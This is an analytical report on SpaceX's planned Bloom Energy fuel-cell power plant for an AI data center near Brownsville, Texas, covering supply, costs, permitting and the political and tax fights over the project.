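Even if Bloom sent SpaceX every fuel cell it made, it could not supply all 4.3 gigawatts before about March 2028. Giving SpaceX half of its output looks achievable, but would leave only 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 for all other customers, including Oracle and AEP. At that share, doubling production again during 2028 would let Bloom finish only about four months sooner, in October 2028.

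中财网 reports that construction is due to begin in December 2026 and operation in January 2027. Those dates can only apply to the first units, because Bloom could supply about 290 of the 13,000 units in January if half its output went to SpaceX, and SpaceX can't install any until TCEQ approves them. The fuel cells would also contribute little to the 13 gigawatts of data centers that SpaceX wants in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues had already identified more than 9 gigawatts of that by early November, before the fuel-cell application became public.

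SpaceX could get its units sooner if another buyer fell behind. Sridhar told investors in July that Bloom's units are identical and easy to move between sites, according to StatementDog's transcript, *Bloom Energy Corporation (BE) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Bloom's contracts let it redirect equipment when a project is late. Oracle agreed to buy up to 2.45 gigawatts for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, and Bloom could offer some of those units to SpaceX while that project waits for its permit. Bloom could also sell SpaceX's units to another buyer if the Texas permit took too long.

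Bloom said in October that it was shipping its first equipment to Texas, without naming the customer. That is weak evidence of a deal with SpaceX, since dozens of other companies are building data centers in the state.

### Scandium and ceramic cells

Scandium is the material most likely to limit production. Fuel-cell makers add the metal to the ceramic layer to help oxygen ions pass through. The world produces only tens of tons of scandium oxide a year, much of it in China, which has required export licenses for scandium since April 2025.

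Bloom's managers told investors in July that they had identified enough scandium for 25 gigawatts of fuel cells without relying on China. SpaceX's plant would use about a sixth of that. Hunterbrook Media, whose fund had bet against Bloom, reported the same month that Bloom does get scandium from China. Bloom has repeatedly denied this, according to Patel. Both sides have money at stake, and neither has published enough evidence to settle the question. A supplier's name and a signed contract would be more useful to SpaceX than the 25-gigawatt total, because scandium in ore or waste still has to be refined.

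For the ceramic cells, manufacturing is a bigger problem than materials. SpaceX's plant would need about 66,000 power modules with hundreds of cells in each, or tens of millions of cells. Bloom has to make each cell thin, flat and free of cracks, so a small rise in the reject rate could cut output noticeably. Bloom lists manufacturing defects, supply constraints and its ability to expand capacity among the risks to its business.

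Bloom must also use some of its output to replace worn modules. If SpaceX replaced its modules every five years, it would need about 0.86 gigawatts of new ones each year, nearly a fifth of the production Thayer expects. Replacing them every three years would take 1.4 gigawatts a year, about as much as Bloom now ships to all its customers. SpaceX wouldn't need many replacements until after 2030, but Bloom's earlier customers need them now. Thayer's forecast, as reported, doesn't separate new units from replacements.

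### What the fuel cells would cost

At AEP's price of about $3,000 per kilowatt, 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells would cost $12.9 billion before installation. In 2025 Bloom's customers paid it an average of another 13 percent for installation, which would bring the total to about $14.6 billion. But Bloom barely broke even on that work, and it now plans to advise on installation at large sites instead of doing it. SpaceX would then have to hire its own contractors for foundations, gas pipes and wiring. The finished plant would cost about $15 billion to $17 billion, assuming an upper limit of $4,000 per kilowatt.

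SpaceX may negotiate a better price, since it would be Bloom's largest customer ever. In the second quarter, Bloom spent about 63 cents to make each dollar's worth of equipment, which is $1,900 per kilowatt at AEP's price. Even if Bloom sold at that cost, SpaceX would pay about $8 billion for the fuel cells.

A federal tax credit could reduce the cost of the fuel cells more than any likely discount. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the 2025 budget law, offers a 30 percent credit for fuel cells whose construction begins after 2025, even if they run on natural gas, but not for gas turbines. If SpaceX or the plant's owner qualified, the credit would be worth $4 billion to $5 billion and would reduce the net cost to between $10 billion and $12 billion.

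SpaceX may not pay for the fuel cells up front. Most of Bloom's customers pay over time, either per kilowatt-hour or for the capacity they use, while an investor such as Brookfield buys and owns the equipment. This would spread SpaceX's cost over many years, but the payments would have to include the investor's profit.

### Compared with turbines

The next table compares the costs of three kinds of 4.3-gigawatt plant running at full output. It uses the heat rates and the illustrative gas price of $3 per million Btu from the fuel calculations above. The turbine prices and maintenance costs are rough industry ranges for 2026, before any tax credit.

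| Equipment | Installed cost per kW | Installed cost, 4.3 GW | Gas, per year | Maintenance, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | $3,400–$4,000 | $15–17 billion | $0.8 billion | $0.65–1.3 billion |
| Combined-cycle turbines | $2,000–$3,000 | $9–13 billion | $0.7 billion | about $0.2 billion |
| Simple-cycle turbines | $1,000–$1,800 | $4–8 billion | $1.1 billion | about $0.2 billion |

Fuel cells cost much more to maintain than turbines, mainly because their modules wear out. The table's lower maintenance figure, about $150 per kilowatt a year, is Bloom's 2025 service revenue of $228 million divided by a fleet of 1.5 gigawatts. The higher figure is based on a 500-megawatt sale to the South Korean company SK ecoplant. According to Patel, Bloom valued that sale at $4.5 billion including service, or $9,000 per kilowatt. Subtracting $3,000 for the equipment and spreading the rest over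 an assumed 20 years gives $300 per kilowatt a year.

The contract would determine who pays if the modules wear out early. A 2025 agreement with Fresno County, California, requires Bloom to repair or replace a system within 90 days if its cumulative efficiency is below a set level at the end of a calendar year. A similar promise would protect SpaceX from the cost of new modules, but not fully from lost computing time, which could cost far more than the penalties Bloom usually pays.

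Gas and maintenance for the fuel cells would cost about $38 to $55 per megawatt-hour, compared with $25 for combined-cycle turbines and $35 for simple-cycle turbines. Fuel cells use less gas than simple-cycle turbines, but at the lower maintenance estimate, gas would have to rise to about $4.50 per million Btu before that saving covered their extra maintenance. The tax credit could bring their purchase price close to that of a combined-cycle plant, but it would not make them cheaper to run.

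### Why SpaceX might pay more for fuel cells

SpaceX would mainly be paying to get power sooner. Sridhar says turbine makers' order books extend to 2029 and beyond. Sridhar competes with them, but the claim roughly fits the early-2030s backlog that Сизов reports. Nebius canceled orders for turbines and engines this year and bought Bloom's fuel cells instead.

Bloom has delivered quickly to smaller sites. It supplied power to an Oracle data center in Utah in 55 days. For Nebius in New Jersey, it had a planning board's approval within three months of signing the contract and had the first power ready two months after that. Both timelines end at first power, which can arrive long before a plant is complete.

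Getting power sooner is a strong reason to choose fuel cells for the first gigawatt, but a weaker one for the last. SpaceX could start training models with a few hundred megawatts of fuel cells and add computers as more arrived, while a large turbine produces no power until it is finished. But if Bloom needed until February 2029 to deliver the whole order, some turbines ordered today might arrive at about the same time as the last fuel cells. SpaceX could reasonably buy fuel cells for the first stage and decide on the rest later.

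Citing the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, Sridhar told investors in October that each quarter of delay costs a one-gigawatt data center $10 billion in revenue. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that 10 gigawatts could bring SpaceX more than $300 billion a year, or about $7.5 billion per gigawatt each quarter. Both estimates are of revenue, not profit, and a data center that trains SpaceX's own satellite model instead of renting out computing may earn nothing directly for years. But running fuel cells would cost only $0.1 billion to $0.3 billion more per gigawatt each year than running combined-cycle turbines. If SpaceX earned a tenth of the estimated revenue as profit, getting power one quarter sooner would cover more than two years of that extra cost.

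Permitting is a smaller advantage than Bloom suggests. In July Sridhar said customers could get air permits faster with Bloom's equipment than with turbines. 董 reports that by October the company was advertising fuel cells as needing no air permit at all. That may be true of small installations in some states, but SpaceX had to apply for a permit for this plant. Its advantage is that 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells can fit just under a permitting threshold that the same capacity in turbines would far exceed.

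Most developers still choose something else. Fuel cells account for only about 3 percent of planned on-site gas power, according to 中财网.

### What $24 billion would buy

SpaceX's $24 billion comes to about $5.6 billion per gigawatt of fuel cells. In August 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The next table shows the estimated cost of the whole Brownsville project, assuming the fuel cells supply 3.4 gigawatts on average. SpaceX plans to use its own chips, so the table includes a case where its chips cost half as much as Nvidia's.

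| Item | Assumed price | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells, installed | $3,400–$4,000 per kilowatt | $15–17 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and wiring | $10–15 billion per gigawatt | $34–51 billion |
| SpaceX's own chips and servers | $17.5 billion per gigawatt | about $60 billion |
| Or Nvidia's chips and servers | $35 billion per gigawatt | about $119 billion |

SpaceX would spend about $110 billion to $130 billion if it used its own chips, around five times the announced amount, and about $170 billion to $190 billion if it used Nvidia's. SpaceX may build cheaply, but even at $5 billion per gigawatt, the buildings would cost $17 billion. The buildings and fuel cells together would cost more than $30 billion, not including chips.

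The $24 billion makes more sense for a first phase, which is how Jagran describes it. SpaceX would need about 1.26 gigawatts of fuel cells to supply one gigawatt on average. The fuel cells would cost $4 billion to $5 billion and the buildings $10 billion to $15 billion, leaving $4 billion to $10 billion for chips. At the lower chip price, that would fill between a fifth and slightly more than half of the space.

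SpaceX may also have left some costs out. If an investor owned the fuel cells, $24 billion could pay for buildings to house 1.6 to 2.4 gigawatts of computers, but not for the computers. Or the gas plant in SpaceX's county tax application may be the turbines, which would cost far less than 4.3 gigawatts of fuel cells. A tax agreement with the city of Starbase could show which costs SpaceX included if it listed buildings, power equipment and computers separately.

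## Who decides, and what could delay or stop the project

TCEQ is one of the few bodies that could stop the fuel cells, by refusing the air permit. If the agency takes as long as it did with the gas turbines, it will decide around 21 January 2027. Two days earlier, Texas is due to inaugurate a new governor, Gina Hinojosa, who has promised to pause data center approvals. Cameron County has refused the project a tax break, which raises its cost but doesn't stop it.

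### Governor Abbott's pause

Greg Abbott, the outgoing Republican governor, once promoted Texas as a center of AI development. In August 2026, with opposition to data centers growing in both parties, he told the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center trying to connect, and he paused new connections during the audit. On 21 September, 13 days after SpaceX registered its turbines, he extended the pause to environmental permits in a letter to TCEQ.

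Abbott's letter to TCEQ gave two conditions for ending the pause, which could be met weeks apart. He told the agency to wait until ERCOT "completes its review", according to *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026), a reprint from The Texas Tribune. *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026) quotes another line, which barred approvals only "until this information is acquired".

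On 19 October the environmental groups FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen published a list of 35 steps that TCEQ had taken on data center permits since the order. The agency had fast-tracked or assigned engineers to 14 applications, approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects, certified emissions estimates for seven and issued public notices for three.

Abbott's press secretary, Andrew Mahaleris, replied that TCEQ had approved no permits and indicated that the pause didn't cover processing. That answers the complaint about the 14 applications and the three notices, but not the one about stormwater, because a builder needs stormwater approval before clearing and grading a large site. A day later, a TCEQ spokesman said the agency had suspended the stormwater permits that Public Citizen had identified, according to Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center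 permits*. TCEQ must therefore have issued them. After suspending them, it shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications so that staff could check each one.

TCEQ also told Abbott that its staff were screening pending applications to see which ones the order covered. It interpreted the order to include infrastructure "directly supporting data centers". SpaceX didn't mention a data center in its turbine registration, so the staff would have needed other information to know that the turbines would support one. SpaceX states in the fuel-cell application that the power is for training an AI model, so a new pause with the same wording would clearly cover it.

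### How the pause ended

Hinojosa, a Democrat, defeated Abbott on 3 November. On 13 November, Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about data centers' effects on communities. SpaceX's fuel-cell application is dated the same day, but nothing public connects the two. TCEQ had resumed approving permits by 16 November, when it approved SpaceX's turbines.

ERCOT had gathered the information but not reported on it. On 5 November it told state electricity regulators that it had answers from about 430 of 465 projects (93 percent), and it plans to deliver its full findings on 10 December. TCEQ's decision to resume is consistent with Abbott's phrase about acquiring information, but not with the one about completing the review.

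Public Citizen accuses TCEQ of restarting without telling the public. The group's Kathryn Guerra objects that the agency hasn't shared ERCOT's results with communities or explained how it will use them. The group wants TCEQ's commissioners to resign.

ERCOT's findings may include little about the Brownsville project because Abbott asked for an audit of data centers that want to join the grid, and SpaceX plans to generate all its own power. The findings would still give Hinojosa and the Legislature evidence for new rules, which could also apply to off-grid sites.

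### What remains of TCEQ's review

As of early December, TCEQ had not ruled on the fuel cells. According to 凤凰网科技, it also hadn't answered TechCrunch's questions about whether it would count them together with the turbines. The remaining steps depend on which kind of permit SpaceX requested. The times below are typical, not deadlines for this application.

| Step | Standard permit | Case-by-case permit or PSD review |
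|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Days to a few weeks | A few weeks, followed by a first public notice |
| Technical review | A few weeks | Several months, ending in a draft permit |
| Public comments | None | At least 30 days |
| Hearing | None | Months more, if the commissioners grant one |
| Decision | Executive director | Executive director, or the commissioners after a hearing |
| Appeal to a state court | Usually within 30 days | Usually within 30 days, after asking TCEQ to reconsider |

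TCEQ generally aims to process a standard permit in about 45 days, a case-by-case permit in about nine months and a PSD permit in about a year. Counted from 13 November, those targets would fall on 28 December 2026, in late August 2027 and in November 2027.

TCEQ took 69 days to approve the turbines, but Abbott's pause was in effect for 53 of those days. TCEQ could therefore approve the fuel cells faster, possibly before Hinojosa takes office. The review could also take longer, because the application is much larger and raises the question of whether the two plants are one project. Each request for more information, such as a wiring diagram or a more precise carbon monoxide rate, could add days or weeks.

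Opponents of a standard permit can challenge TCEQ's approval in a state district court in Travis County, but they usually have only 30 days to sue and may not hear of the approval in time. For the turbines, the deadline is around 16 December. A lawsuit doesn't automatically stop construction, so opponents would also have to persuade a judge to order a halt. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to a federal suit under the Clean Air Act.

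### What Hinojosa has promised

Hinojosa pledged to halt data center approvals until lawmakers introduce "real protections" for Texans, according to Edwards. The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026) describes a pause on new approvals until the Legislature passes such protections, and the Gilmer Mirror also reports that the pause would last until legislators pass new laws.

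Two other accounts describe the pause differently. Twin Cities News Talk's *Hinojosa Seeks Halt On New Texas Data Centers* (2026) describes a pause lasting only until the Legislature meets in January. That can't be right, because the Legislature convenes on 12 January, a week before Hinojosa can order anything. *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day* (Giella, 2026) describes a promise to halt construction. That would affect SpaceX immediately, while a pause on new approvals would not affect its turbine permit.

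Hinojosa's program also includes community input, union labor requirements and an end to tax subsidies. Of these, a right to community input would affect SpaceX most if the company is using a standard permit. The other two would mainly raise its costs.

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responded that its members would keep building. President Trump said he would work with states that want the projects.

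### What a new governor can do

Three commissioners run TCEQ and choose its executive director, who approves standard permits. Steven Schar held that post on an interim basis in October. The commissioners serve six-year terms, and a new governor can't dismiss those a predecessor appointed, which limits the governor's control over the agency.

Hinojosa's fastest option is to send TCEQ a letter like Abbott's. Its legal force would be uncertain, but Abbott's appointees accepted his letter as a reason to stop issuing permits, so it would be awkward for them to argue that a governor lacks that power. If they complied, SpaceX could sue, arguing that TCEQ has a duty to act on an application that meets every legal requirement. A court might take months to decide, which would delay the permit even if SpaceX won.

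Hinojosa could appoint at least two new commissioners, according to *What the Texas blue wave could mean* (Guajardo, 2026). One of the three commissioners' terms ends every second August, so the first vacancy would normally come in August 2027 and the second in August 2029. Unless a commissioner left early, Hinojosa's appointees would not be a majority until long after TCEQ had decided on the fuel cells. The state Senate must also confirm each appointee by a two-thirds vote. Hinojosa could choose a new chair from the sitting commissioners much sooner.

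Legislation would bring the most lasting change. Lawmakers could require notice for standard permits, set emission limits for data center plants or enact a moratorium. The regular session lasts 140 days, and lawmakers can't normally pass bills in the first 60 days unless the governor declares the subject an emergency. A new law takes effect about three months after the session ends unless two-thirds of each chamber votes for an earlier date.

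The table combines announced dates with ones calculated from the application date and the usual Texas calendar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Starbase votes on a city tax break |
| 10 December | ERCOT reports its findings on data centers |
| About 16 December | Time runs out for a state court appeal against the turbine approval |
| 28 December | TCEQ's usual 45-day target for a standard permit |
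| 12 January 2027 | The Legislature convenes |
| 19 January | Hinojosa takes office |
| 21 January | TCEQ decides on the fuel cells, at the turbines' pace |
| 31 May | The regular session ends |
| 30 August | Most new laws take effect |
| 31 August | The first TCEQ commissioner's term ends |

TCEQ could decide on a standard permit before Hinojosa had any power to delay it. A case-by-case permit or a PSD review would last through the whole legislative session and could face new rules before TCEQ reached a decision. SpaceX therefore has a political reason, as well as a commercial one, to keep emissions below 250 tons and avoid the longer process.

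### Whether Texas could withdraw a permit

Once TCEQ had approved the fuel cells, Hinojosa could not cancel the permit by announcing a pause, because a change of policy is not grounds for revoking it. TCEQ can revoke or suspend a permit if the holder breaks its terms or got it by misrepresenting or leaving out important facts. It must first give the holder notice and a chance to contest the decision.

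Under the rule about missing facts, TCEQ would have grounds to reopen the matter if SpaceX got the permit by describing its two power projects as independent and its own plans later showed one connected system. Opponents could also ask a court, without the governor's help, to rule that the plant had needed a federal permit all along.

TCEQ suspended stormwater permits within weeks of issuing them in October, but it had issued them during the governor's pause and to projects that had barely begun. SpaceX would fight much harder over an air permit for a plant worth about $15 billion.

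The Legislature would also have trouble canceling existing permits, because the Texas Constitution forbids retroactive laws and such a statute would probably be challenged in court. TCEQ could instead tighten the conditions of the standard permit for everyone who uses it, but it would have to take public comments first and give existing plants time to comply.

A Texas air permit generally lapses if the holder doesn't begin construction within 18 months, although TCEQ can extend the deadline. Bloom could probably supply SpaceX with the first units well within that period, even if the last ones arrived in 2029.

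A later pause could still limit the project's growth, because SpaceX would need new approvals to add generators.

### Cameron County's vote

SpaceX asked Cameron County on 15 October for a ten-year exemption from county property tax and revised the request on 9 November. It offered annual payments in place of some of the tax. On 17 November the commissioners voted three to two against going further with the request.

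Commissioners were voting only on whether to publish notice of a hearing on 29 December, according to Mosbrucker-Garza (2026), in *Cameron County commissioners block tax break request for SpaceX’s $24B data center*. They had already discussed the deal for several hours in closed session. County Judge Eddie Treviño Jr., who leads the commission, and Commissioner Joey Lopez voted in favor. Lopez told the television station KRGV that the county should have seen all the figures before saying yes or no, and that the request was now "dead".

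Neither Edwards nor Marigny explains the three votes against. Lopez has a fair point that a hearing would not have committed the county to anything and might have produced a better offer. But the commissioners knew that SpaceX was asking for a full exemption, and the company had already bought turbines and started work on the site. They could reasonably have doubted that SpaceX needed a tax break to build there.

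SpaceX responded on 19 November that the payments would have given the county a steadier income. Computers lose taxable value quickly, so ordinary tax revenue from a data center can fall sharply from year to year, and a small county could benefit from predictable payments. But SpaceX would have little financial reason to propose the deal unless it expected to pay less in total.

The county tax at stake would be roughly $59 million in the first year, based on SpaceX's figure of $13.8 billion for the project's taxable value and an assumed rate of 43 cents per $100. Over ten years, the tax would total about $590 million if the value held steady, or about $265 million if it fell by a fifth each year. Those totals are 1.1 to 2.5 percent of the $24 billion investment, before subtracting the payments SpaceX offered. Gas for one year of running the fuel cells at full output would cost more than either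 ten-year total.

The county's decision is therefore unlikely to change SpaceX's plans. The company has not said it will cancel or move the project, and it can submit a new request. An earlier ten-year county tax break for SpaceX ended in 2025 (Mosbrucker-Garza, 2026, *SpaceX’s old tax breaks in Cameron County expired last year*).

### The vote in Starbase

On 9 December, the city of Starbase will vote on whether to grant its own ten-year, 100 percent tax exemption. *SpaceX seeks tax break from Texas city, led by SpaceX executives* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the 444-acre tract is within the city's limits. If so, Starbase has added land that Brownsville gave up earlier in the year.

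Two of the three people who will vote work for SpaceX. The mayor, Bobby Peden, is SpaceX's vice president for testing and launches in Texas. Jordan Buss, a city commissioner, is the company's senior director of environmental, health and safety matters. The third voter, Lois Wallace, doesn't work for the company.

Texas law normally requires local officials to declare a substantial interest in a business and abstain from decisions that would specially benefit it. But if most members of a governing body declare similar interests, they may all vote. Peden and Buss make up a majority, so the exception could let both take part. Approval is very likely and would cost Starbase tax revenue, but not the county.

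### What supporters and critics say

SpaceX says the project has already created more than 3,000 construction jobs. That is over half the number in its county application, which suggests that work is well under way. The company expects only 500 permanent jobs, about one for every $48 million invested. If the county had waived all its tax for ten years, it would have given up between $530,000 and $1.2 million per permanent job, before counting SpaceX's payments.

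SpaceX says its data centers will bring substantial new revenue for schools and public services. The company is seeking two full tax exemptions, but neither the city nor the county can waive school taxes, so its claim about schools is more convincing than the exemptions may suggest. Critics, whom Marigny quotes only in general terms, ask why large corporations should get tax breaks when their projects put new demands on roads, utilities and other services.

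SpaceX has pledged $200 million to expand Brownsville's water and wastewater systems, and the size of the pledge suggests that it expects to use them. Cooling several gigawatts of computers could take a lot of water in a drought-prone region. SpaceX plans to use dry cooling, which needs far less water, at a data center in Arizona. Making a similar commitment in Texas would answer critics better than expanding the water systems would.

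Guerra and other environmental advocates object mainly to how TCEQ makes its decisions. Sam Law, a researcher at FracTracker Alliance, called the pause and its end "political theatre" and asked for a true moratorium. Neither Guerra nor Law was commenting on the fuel cells, which SpaceX had not yet made public. A group that opposes the turbines because of their NOx emissions might reasonably prefer fuel cells as a replacement, but not if SpaceX builds both.

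The tract is near a ship channel where companies are already building terminals to export liquefied natural gas. Supporters can point out that the area is industrial, but opponents can answer that each new plant adds to the pollution and traffic from earlier projects.

### Who can block the project

| Body | What it controls | Could it block the project? |
|---|---|---|
| TCEQ | The fuel cells' air permit | It could block the fuel cells, but not the buildings |
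| State and federal courts | Whether the permits are lawful | They could cancel a permit or order a fuller review |
| Legislature | State permitting law | It could, but probably too late for this application |
| Governor | Directives and appointments | Not alone, but a pause could delay approval |
| ERCOT | Connections to the grid | No, unless SpaceX decides to connect |
| Cameron County | County property tax | No, it can only make the project more expensive |
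| City of Starbase | City tax and local land use | Yes in principle, but SpaceX employees hold most of the votes |
| City of Brownsville | Its water and sewer service | Probably not, but it could raise costs or cause delays |

Texas counties have almost no zoning power, so Cameron County can't hold a land-use vote on the data center. Brownsville gave up its own power to regulate the land when it removed the tract from the city. Counties in some other states have much more power. In Arizona, SpaceX needs a special land-use authorization from Cochise County for a planned $50 billion data center. The county's planning commission is due to vote on the authorization on 9 December and could reject it. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, has asked the commission to wait for state and federal reviews, arguing that the site could use up to six gigawatts.

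If TCEQ denied the fuel-cell permit, SpaceX could still finish the buildings and run part of the data center on its approved turbines, which have roughly a sixth of the fuel cells' capacity. SpaceX could then apply for a smaller fuel-cell plant, or accept PSD review and wait.
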